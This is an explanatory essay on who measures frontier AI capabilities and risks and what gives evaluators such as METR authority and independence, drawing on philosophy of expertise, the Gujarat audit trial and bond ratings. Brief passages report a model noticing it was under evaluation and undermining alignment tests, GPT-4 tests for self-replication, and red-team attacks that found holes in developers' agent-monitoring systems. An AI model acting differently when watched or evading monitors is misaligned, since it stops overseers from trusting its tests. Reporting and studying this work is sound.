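# Who produces authoritative measurement of frontier AI capabilities and risks

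## What is measured, and who measures it

Measurement of frontier AI means finding out what the most capable AI models can do, and what dangers follow, by testing the models and examining the companies that build them. Both a percentage on a public leaderboard and a long written judgement on whether a model is safe to release count as measurements. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of this work themselves. Nonprofits, testing firms, government institutes and university researchers do the rest, usually with less time and access.

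The word "frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, uses it loosely for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is more precise, counting a general-purpose model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Under this definition, a model can leave the frontier without changing, and measurements of the frontier go out of date as fast as developers release new models.

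### One claim, four kinds of check

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "cannot help a novice build a biological weapon". Real developers set safety thresholds in very similar words.

The easiest check to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method that lets anyone compare models. In biology, developers have used LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions test knowledge close to what an attacker might want. The industry-led Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the usual reasoning: if a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, the new one is probably safe too. A higher score doesn't prove much about risk, because a model may answer virology exam questions correctly and still be poor at coaching someone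 with no laboratory experience.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when prompted to perform as well as it can, and may include a benchmark. For the weapon claim, experts might first identify the bottleneck that stops most beginners, such as laboratory skill, and testers would then check whether the model helps people get past it. A more direct method, which the Frontier Model Forum calls threat simulation, has novices work through a stand-in for the main steps, some with the model and some without it. Testers often want a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because a refusal is evidence about the safeguard, not the underlying ability.

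Even a careful simulation can fail to settle whether a model helps beginners. Suppose sixty volunteers take part, half of them with the model, and six of the thirty who have it finish the sequence, compared with three of the thirty who don't. The gap is ten percentage points, but in groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 8 to plus 28. The result is therefore consistent with the model giving no help and with it nearly quadrupling a beginner's chances, so a developer could not honestly conclude that it "cannot help." Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and that the developers released the models with additional safeguards.

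A risk assessment asks how likely harm is and how bad it would be. It combines capability results with evidence about whether the safeguards hold, whether the company watches for misuse, and whether an attacker could get the materials. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for its 2023 model, distinguishes capability from risk. It reports that GPT-4 shortened some weapons-related research by several hours, but that an attacker would still need equipment and controlled items. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British AI Security Institute, says that evaluation results do not translate into risk assessments without detailed modelling of the paths to harm. So the invented claim could be false as a statement about capability even if the model adds little risk. It could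 also be true on the day of the test and false a month later, once somebody connects the model to better tools.

An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard and ends in a formal opinion. An auditor of the weapon claim would ask whether the company ran the tests its own safety policy promised, whether the results support the published claim, and whether the model on sale is the one it tested. The auditor might do all this without querying the model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, although they counted the US nonprofit evaluator METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report as an early example at the lowest level of assurance.

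### Why a model is harder to measure than a temperature

AI measurement has no fixed reference point like the melting point of ice, which can be used to check thermometers that disagree. A 70% score on one biology benchmark cannot be converted into an equivalent score on another. The closest thing to a natural unit is METR's "time horizon", which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. Time is a real unit, but the result still depends on whose tasks are included.

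Small choices in test design also affect scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Benchmarks can also fail to detect changes in a model's behavior. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

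Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. A failed test shows only that this tester, with these methods, did not get the model to succeed. The AI Security Institute lists ways of getting more out of a model: rewording the prompts, training it further on the task, breaking its safeguards, or building a harness, the software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts. The institute does not claim to come near what a well-motivated attacker could extract. The weapon claim is therefore true only as far as the testers managed to find out. Evaluators who tune a harness on the same tasks they score will instead overstate the model's ability, so careful ones use separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

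Some models can recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour. The model mentioned that it might be under evaluation so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as people intend.

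Tests also become less useful over time. Questions leak into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability, or models improve until they all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats this saturation as a structural consequence of public test sets, and proposes that independent bodies keep test sets that developers never see. Secrecy addresses the leaks, but someone still has to write harder questions as models improve.

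The developer owns the model and decides who may test it before release and for how long. It may also run stronger systems internally than any it sells. Evaluators who rely on the public API have even less control. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models mid-test, which invalidated the earlier results, and have swapped in weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded.

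### The measurers

Developers run the most tests and have by far the best access. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to separate the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it. That helps with objectivity, but both groups are still paid by a company that wants to release the model.

Contractors do work that needs outside expertise. OpenAI hired cybersecurity specialists to test whether GPT-4 could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of experts devised their own biological scenarios, ran them on a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests, and scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

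Nonprofit evaluators tend to specialise. METR focuses on how far models can act on their own, and Apollo Research on scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI included in its outside testing of GPT-5. Epoch AI runs benchmarks and compiles data on the industry. The *International AI Safety Report* takes its estimates of training costs from Epoch. Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI serve buyers and mostly test released models. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index and reports it alongside price and speed, while Vals AI favours professional tasks in fields such as law and finance.

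The UK and US governments have their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Both can use secret information about weapons and attackers that private testers lack. The EU AI Office mainly supervises developers, and receives reports of serious incidents from those that have signed the EU's code of practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the European Commission has committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

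Academics design many of the tests and study how testing is done. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), for example, maps what developers and outsiders evaluate and where both leave gaps. Most academics have no more access to frontier models than ordinary customers do.

### First, second and third parties

People in the field sort these bodies by their relation to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) defines a first party as the developer itself, a second party as one working for the developer under contract, and a third party as one independent of the developer. Usage varies, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts as a third party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which would include the developer's employees on other teams.

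Under the stricter scheme, much of the work done by OpenAI's outside assessors is second-party, although OpenAI calls them third parties. They sign non-disclosure agreements, OpenAI offers all of them compensation (some decline it), and it reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts it has released refer to the assessor as "Supplier". An organisation can also change category between projects, testing an unreleased model under contract one month and a public model independently the next. "Outside evaluator" is the safer term because it means only that the evaluator is not part of the developer.

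The distinction matters for law because most rules don't require third-party assessment. Of 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some offer a choice between the two.

### From GPT-4 to work inside the companies

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, and had engaged more than 50 by the time it released the model in March 2023. One team, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), later became METR. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help, and found that the versions it had were ineffective at this. ARC could not train the model further for the task and never had the final version. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the work as an informal pilot under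 a non-disclosure agreement, with no formal expectation that it would inform the release, and not as the audit some people took it to be.

Governments entered the field in November 2023. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, presented Britain's new AI Safety Institute as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The institute's *Fourth progress report* records that 11 countries and the leading companies agreed at that month's Bletchley Park summit to collaborate on safety evaluations. The United States also set up an institute, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on 29 August 2024 to give it early access to major new models. Both institutes took their current names in 2025.

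In 2026 evaluators began working inside the companies. METR lists a three-week engagement in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. By autumn Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to broader arrangements, known as embedded assessments.

### Who acts on the results

Developers use measurements to make release decisions. In their safety frameworks, they name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards. If a test finds one of these capabilities or cannot rule it out, they strengthen safeguards or test further. Developers also use outside results. Brundage and colleagues note that the British and American institutes identified safety issues that developers then addressed before launch.

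Regulators and legislators decide whether to write rules and whether a company has followed them. Deciding when to act is difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules based on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected.

Investors and insurers need results they can compare across companies to decide what to fund or cover, and at what price. Businesses choosing a model to build on have much the same need. One-off tests under private contracts rarely supply such results, and some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI harms from their coverage altogether.

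Journalists decide which model to describe as the leader and which safety claims to repeat as fact. They can almost never rerun a test, so they rely on the reputation of whoever ran it. They also report evaluators' doubts to the public. In 2024, TIME quoted METR's policy director, Chris Painter, as saying "The evals are not ready," at a time when companies and governments were already building their safety plans around such tests.

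## What gives a measurer authority

A measurer has authority when people accept its results and act on them without redoing the work. Journalists, ministers deciding whether to worry about a new model, and insurers pricing a policy all rely on whoever ran the test, because they can't rerun it themselves.

A measurer has authority with a particular audience and on a particular question. A software firm may rely on Artificial Analysis to decide which model to buy, but a biosecurity official may not rely on it for anything. The audience must also accept the measurement because of who produced it. If a regulator believes a report only because its own staff repeated the tests, the staff had the authority. One rough test of authority is how much less people would believe or act on the same report if it came from a stranger.

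Accuracy is whether a result matches the facts. A mandate is an official assignment to measure, and popularity is how many people know a result and repeat it. None of these always goes together with authority, as some hypothetical cases show.

### Four imaginary testers

A measurer has authority when people act on its results without first repeating the tests. Suppose a graduate student working alone correctly shows that a public model can break into a hospital network. She posts the result on her own site, and nobody acts on it. Her result is accurate, but she has no authority. If an engineer at the developer then repeats the test and confirms the result, and the company restricts the model, it has acted on the engineer's word. The student gains authority if people who remember this result act on her next one without repeating the test. She doesn't need to be famous, because one reader is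 enough if that reader is the engineer who can restrict the model.

A government agency with a legal duty to test every frontier model has nothing to report about an unreleased model if the developer refuses to hand it over. The agency could test the version on public sale, but the developer would answer that the unreleased version behaves differently. The agency would still have authority on the refusal itself, because everybody would believe its announcement that the company had refused.

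Under this definition, a measurer can have authority without deserving it, because authority depends on how people treat its results. Suppose a website ranks models by visitors' votes on which of two answers they prefer, and a hospital picks the top model to summarise patient notes. The ranking has authority with the hospital, which accepted the result and acted on it without redoing the work. A measurer deserves authority when its results are reliable on the question its audience is using them to answer. This ranking doesn't, because the hospital needed an accurate model and the voters were mostly rewarding a friendly tone. A ranking that millions of people read but nobody used to choose a model would be popular without having authority.

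Finally, an evaluator might correctly report that an unreleased model gives real help with making a nerve agent, but keep the transcripts secret because publishing them would also help attackers. Many more people would believe this report from a long-established weapons laboratory than from an unknown evaluator. Without the transcripts, readers can't distinguish it from a false report, so they have only their opinion of the evaluator to go on. The question is whether it can ever be reasonable to believe a report on that basis.

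### Believing without the evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that this is true even if the layperson could not carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or understand the evidence. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for example that the expert has the training and did the work. These reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself, so a chain of people trusting other people has to end with someone who examined the evidence.

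Hardwig concludes from this that being rational sometimes means not making up one's own mind. Laypeople may raise objections, but they have to let the expert decide whether the objections are any good. Experts have to defer in the same way within their own fields. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which took about 50 person-years of work on equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained.

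Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts the dependence but disputes the claim that B has no evidence, and argues that dropping that claim avoids the paradoxes in Hardwig's position. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature even for someone who couldn't build a thermometer. The dispute changes little for AI measurement, because on either view B needs grounds for thinking that the tester is reliable.

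Hardwig does let laypeople refuse to defer when they have reason to think the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He says such charges matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself and will detect a colleague's bias. AI measurement often lacks this safeguard because most experts have no access to unreleased models. Without access, a professor of machine learning is in a layperson's position and can't check a claim about such a model any better than a journalist can.

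Hardwig offers less help to a layperson facing two experts who disagree, a problem the philosopher Alvin Goldman took up in *Experts* (2001). Goldman distinguishes an objective expert, who has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, from a reputational expert, who is widely believed to be an objective expert. This matches the difference between deserving authority and merely having it. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests, and their track records.

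### Goldman's tests, tried on an evaluator

METR is a convenient evaluator to try them on, since it publishes a good deal about itself.

Laypeople can judge a measurer partly by how it argues. Few can tell whether a set of software tasks fairly represents AI research, but they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 onwards, so readers can compare the company's reasoning with an outsider's criticism. The test favours polished debaters, as Goldman warns, and it covers only arguments made in public.

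Agreement from other experts seems easier, because anyone can count heads. Goldman shows with probability theory why counting isn't enough. Let H be the claim that a model can do some dangerous task, and let X and Y be two evaluators who both report H. Their joint report should multiply a reader's odds on H by

[P(X reports H | H) ÷ P(X reports H | not H)] × [P(Y reports H | X reports H, and H) ÷ P(Y reports H | X reports H, and not H)]

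where P(a | b) is the probability of a given b. Suppose the reader starts at even odds, and each evaluator would report H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. X's report multiplies the odds by four, which takes the reader to 80%. If Y worked independently, Y's report multiplies them by four again, and the reader reaches about 94%. But if Y would have followed X just as readily had X been wrong, the second bracket equals one and the reader should stay at 80%.

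AI evaluators borrow one another's methods. METR has written that it aims to build evaluation protocols for governments, companies and other outside testers to use. Sharing protocols is good for the field, but two testers running the same protocol will tend to miss the same things, and a layperson counting endorsements has no way to see those shared gaps.

Appraisals by people who know the field are the easiest evidence to collect. METR lists pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, and technical assistance to the EU AI Office. It is harder to know whether each body examined METR's work or chose it because others had. The UK institute is also a METR donor, and the EU office pays METR under a contract. Paying for work is a stronger endorsement than praising it, but it also gives these bodies some interest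 in METR being good.

To illustrate his test of interests, Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson can apply much of this test to METR, which names many of its funders and reports that it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, and Goldman warns that a research community may exaggerate its evidence to protect its funding. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, so its donors presumably think such mistakes are likely enough to justify funding work to prevent them. Their views could push an evaluator towards alarm, while dependence on developers for access could push it towards reassurance, and these pressures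 may not cancel out.

Track records may be the best evidence, in Goldman's view, because a novice can often check an answer that only an expert could have given in advance. For example, hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Some statements by AI evaluators can be checked this way. TIME reported in March 2024 that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and her team believed that no AI system then on the market could replicate itself, and a single system doing so would have proved them wrong. Barnes also found it hard to be confident that this wouldn't happen within five years, a reasonable view but one that is almost impossible to score. Warnings about risk are even harder to check, because if an evaluator warns of a danger, the developer adds a safeguard and no harm follows, outsiders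 see what they would have seen if the warning had been baseless.

A layperson can look up appraisals of an evaluator and its declared interests in an afternoon, and can check its track record if it makes specific claims and several years pass. The layperson can judge little about the evaluator's arguments beyond how they are presented, or about expert agreement beyond how many experts agree. Appraisals and declared interests show who METR's friends and funders are, but reveal little about whether its measurements are right. Philosophers since Goldman have also objected that weighing credentials and track records properly takes some of the expertise the novice lacks. Goldman himself thought his results gave cause for "neither elation nor gloom". His tests are harder to apply in AI because they compare two rival experts, and on many questions about unreleased models only one outsider has investigated.

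### Numbers for people who distrust experts

People who can't tell good experts from bad can also demand a fixed rule that leaves the expert no discretion. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Porter (1996) restates the thesis of his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that people insist on impersonal rules, often numerical ones, where there is distrust.

His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The Corps used to plan them through informal bargaining with friendly congressmen. A 1936 law then required that the benefits of any flood-control project exceed its costs. Electricity and railway companies, which stood to lose business, attacked the Corps's figures at hearings. The most damaging fight was with another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both agencies wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California,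 and their different ways of counting benefits gave contradictory results. After more than a decade of this, uniform methods looked like the only way to prevent a repeat, even though both agencies would lose some freedom to judge.

American accountants had a similar experience in the 1920s and 1930s. Leading accountants argued that figures mislead without an expert to interpret them, but regulators did not trust the profession to do this and pressed for standard categories. Porter therefore sees heavy reliance on numbers as often a sign of a weak profession. Looking back after 25 years, he described his story as one of "ineluctable distrust" more than of spontaneous trust.

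A rule of this kind usually has to convert different things to a common metric so they can be combined into one number. The engineers had to express a drier town and cheaper freight in dollars before they could add them up. Sociologists call this commensuration and study it as a form of power. Suppose an index includes model A, which scores 90 on coding and 50 on safety, and model B, which scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B wins by 72.5 to 70. If coding counts for 60% and safety for 40%, A wins by 74 to 72. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which model wins, and readers who trust the index are trusting that choice, whether or not they know about it.

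Porter's theory fits AI measurement reasonably well. He holds that informal, unwritten knowledge works best in close-knit groups, while numbers suit audiences who will never meet the expert. Index scores and METR's time horizon do reach a much wider audience than any written review of a risk report. The theory also makes those reviews look odd, because in them an outsider gives an opinion on whether a company's reasoning holds up, which is close to what regulators would not let accountants do. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. AI evaluators currently have a good deal of that discretion, and it is hard to identify who decided to give it to them.

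### How METR came by its standing

Barnes decided to leave OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years as a researcher there. She thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing evaluations. She told TIME that she was also one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside. She started alone, with a project called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center. The project was testing GPT-4 before March 2023, when it had no track record and no well-known measurement. Its standing came from its access to the model, which presumably came from Barnes's skill or from her being known at OpenAI, though an outsider can't tell which.

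Access to GPT-4 soon gave ARC Evals' pilot more authority than its work could support. Some people took the pilot for an audit, evidently just because OpenAI had let outsiders in. ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023 and, to its credit, later corrected this flattering misunderstanding. METR added that it had never meant to claim any oversight role and would be happy to see others take up the testing.

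By March 2024 METR had 20 employees, and TIME described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. The British government had worked with it, and Barack Obama had mentioned it in his statement on President Biden's executive order on AI. METR probably got most of this recognition because it had few rivals. A government that wanted advice from outsiders who had tested unreleased models had almost no other choice, and METR's own staff were saying publicly that the tests were not ready.

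In October 2024 METR announced support from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR describes this as its first funding on an institutional scale. From 2025, its time horizon measure brought it a different audience, because people could quote the number without reading a methods section. Many did, and METR became known to people who didn't know which companies had given it access.

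Since autumn 2025, much of METR's published work has been closer to expert judgement than to scoring. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's response. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misaligned behaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is perhaps the best public evidence of METR's skill so far, because OpenAI's engineers, who have no wish to be embarrassed, can check each vulnerability by trying to reproduce it.

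Public bodies and donors have also come to take METR seriously. Chris Painter, by then METR's president, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about AI agent incidents, including one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August METR had announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. It raised that much partly because of its standing, and the money adds to that standing because it pays for long investigations inside companies, which need staff that a smaller rival can't afford. The same month, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Although the loss was small, the attack is a serious matter because companies trust METR with their secrets.

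On this record, METR's access came first, and the lack of rivals made that access matter more. The time horizon metric then made METR better known. METR may have had the skill from the beginning, but outsiders could see it for themselves only after the other three.

### Whom the public wants to do the testing

In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank focused on technological competition, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests and evaluations before AI systems are released. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. The figures add up to 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one option, and many of the 72% may also want government tests. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, dates the finding to September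 2025 and describes the tests as being of "AI products and services", which would include shopping assistants as well as frontier models.

Poll results on who should measure AI depend heavily on the choices offered. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters with a margin of error of 4.2 points, asked, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" Support was 59%, with 23% opposed and 18% unsure. Respondents had just read a description of the tests that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, followed by a case for and a case against. In another question, 62% preferred that the government set safety standards and evaluate whether companies meet them, while 24% preferred to leave both jobs to the companies. Neither question included independent experts as an option. Nor did *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of 2,000 US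 adults, include them among the six kinds of body it listed as possible managers of powerful AI. Government may look like the public's favourite partly because pollsters so often leave out independent experts.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults also conducted in June, found that 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more "to determine whether the model is safe," 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Yet in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), from the same month, 68% of adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI.

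These surveys measure how popular a type of tester is, but they don't show that any particular evaluator has authority with the public. Most respondents probably couldn't name one. A new organisation that calls itself independent can therefore count on some goodwill before it has measured anything.

### Is it only reputation in a small circle?

A sceptic could argue that evaluators have only a good reputation among a small number of people who know, hire and fund one another, and that "authority" is too grand a word for this. METR's history lends support to this view. Its founder came from OpenAI, its early access was to OpenAI's model, and the British institute that works with it also funds it. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence to his word, however many of them there are. The same applies to an evaluator's supporters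 if they all took their opinion from the same few colleagues.

This describes METR's early years well, but it doesn't show that METR's authority was unfounded. A small audience can matter most if it includes the people who decide whether to release a model. Small groups also do a lot of good science, and the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example relied on colleagues whose work they couldn't check. Authority depends on whether someone in the group has examined the evidence and would have spoken up if it had pointed the other way. METR has shown some sign of this by publishing weaknesses in the internal systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it depends on both for access.

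The sceptic's argument is stronger for audiences outside the field. A court, a foreign government or a hostile senator has no reason to care about an evaluator's reputation among specialists. The Corps of Engineers relied on friendly hearings until railways and electricity companies challenged it, and AI evaluators should expect similar challenges once their findings cost companies serious money. An opponent's lawyers will probably begin with Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer, and ask who pays the evaluator and who gave it access.

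## Independence from the company being measured

A company can influence the measurement of its own models by paying the evaluator, choosing it, cutting off its access to the model, or having a say in what it publishes. The evaluator's staff may also have worked for the company or hope to work there next. An evaluator can be independent of the company in one of these five respects but not the others, so calling it "independent" means little without specifying which respect is meant.

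METR has gone further than most in avoiding financial ties to AI companies. It takes no funding from them and now also turns down donations from people who work at frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in a fundraising post on a forum that METR would accept gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as one example of how METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

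Developers still decide whether METR reviews them. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* how Anthropic invited METR to look into a claim in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could have invited somebody else, or nobody. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's safety policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, could itself have requested a review of the August report, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not. A request from the trust would at least have put the choice one step away from the managers who wrote the report.

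Career ties are harder to see because they belong to individuals. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that people who move from AI companies to evaluators may still own shares they can't yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at a company they have assessed. Barnes complained that soaring pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. An evaluator's employee who is thinking of applying to OpenAI next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever the evaluator's rules on donations.

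Other bodies differ in whether they depend on developers for money, selection or access. The specialists OpenAI hires depend on it for all three. Investors fund Vals AI, which mostly tests models already on sale and so doesn't need a developer's invitation. A university researcher may have no ties to developers, but also no access to unreleased models. A government institute takes no company money, but where testing is voluntary, it still needs the developer to provide the model.

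### The argument that dependence biases findings

People who distrust evaluators with these ties usually have something like the following argument in mind:

1. The evaluator needs future work or future access.
2. The company it measures controls both.
3. The company is less willing to grant them after an unfavourable finding.
4. The evaluator can soften a finding without much risk that anyone will notice.
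5. Therefore, findings drift in the company's favour.

Premises 1 and 2 are clearly true of anyone who tests unreleased models, but premise 3 is less certain. A company that wants to know its own weaknesses may keep inviting the people who find them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both let METR attack their monitoring systems. But a verdict that a company should not release its model is much harder for it to forgive than the discovery of a vulnerability that an engineer can patch in a few days.

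Premise 4 matters most, and a little algebra makes it more exact. Let V be what keeping the client is worth to the evaluator, and d the amount by which a softer report raises the chance of keeping it. Let q be the chance that somebody exposes the softening, and L what exposure would cost. Softening the report pays when

d × V > q × L

Suppose being caught softening a report would cost an evaluator five times what the client is worth, and softening it raises the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points. Softening is then profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 6%. The chance may well be lower than that when nobody else can test the model. Evaluators needn't calculate this consciously. Most people find it easier to give the benefit of the doubt to someone they want to work with again.

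Published findings can favor the company even if every evaluator is honest. If ten careful evaluators would split evenly on whether a model is safe, a company that can guess their views can hire one of the five who would say yes. The public then hears "safe" every time, although a randomly chosen evaluator would have said so half the time.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of this argument comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 a court there ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year randomised trial, reported in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting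 firms* (2013).

The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then just under $1,000, from a central pool. Independent experts rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually about six days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the rechecks, with the least accurate third earning 35,000 rupees and the most accurate 52,500.

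Under the old rules, the audits were highly unreliable. For airborne particles, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, when 59% were. Auditors also reported readings in a narrow band just under the limit for nearly three-quarters of plants, when only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a plant as compliant.

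The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and Stauffer reports in *New approach to emissions auditing* that they were more accurate at the plants under the new rules. So under the old system, auditors who could report accurately were not doing so. Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* equates to a 28% cut in emissions. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

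The old system already had safeguards, which may discourage anyone designing rules for AI. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to requalify every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors whose reports it found inaccurate. Reputation did little to keep auditors honest either. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many of the auditors with the best reputations told Duflo and colleagues that they had scaled back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

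The trial can't show which change produced the results, because random assignment, central payment, rechecks and the higher fee were all introduced together, with the accuracy bonus added a year later. In the formula, random assignment should bring d close to zero, because the plant no longer influences the auditor's next job, while the rechecks raise q. The researchers tested one reform separately by having the regulator's own teams inspect randomly chosen plants more often. Inspections rose from 1.39 to 3.14 a year and citations for violations more than doubled, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a costly penalty.

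### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

The Gujarat auditors were small firms in a market that everybody involved thought was broken. Credit rating agencies are large and famous, and they have a lot of reputation to lose. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates to isolate the effect of who pays.

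One study compared Standard & Poor's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, but a rise in its ratings after that might only have meant that bonds were getting safer. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings provide a benchmark. Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did before it began charging issuers, and the difference disappeared afterwards.

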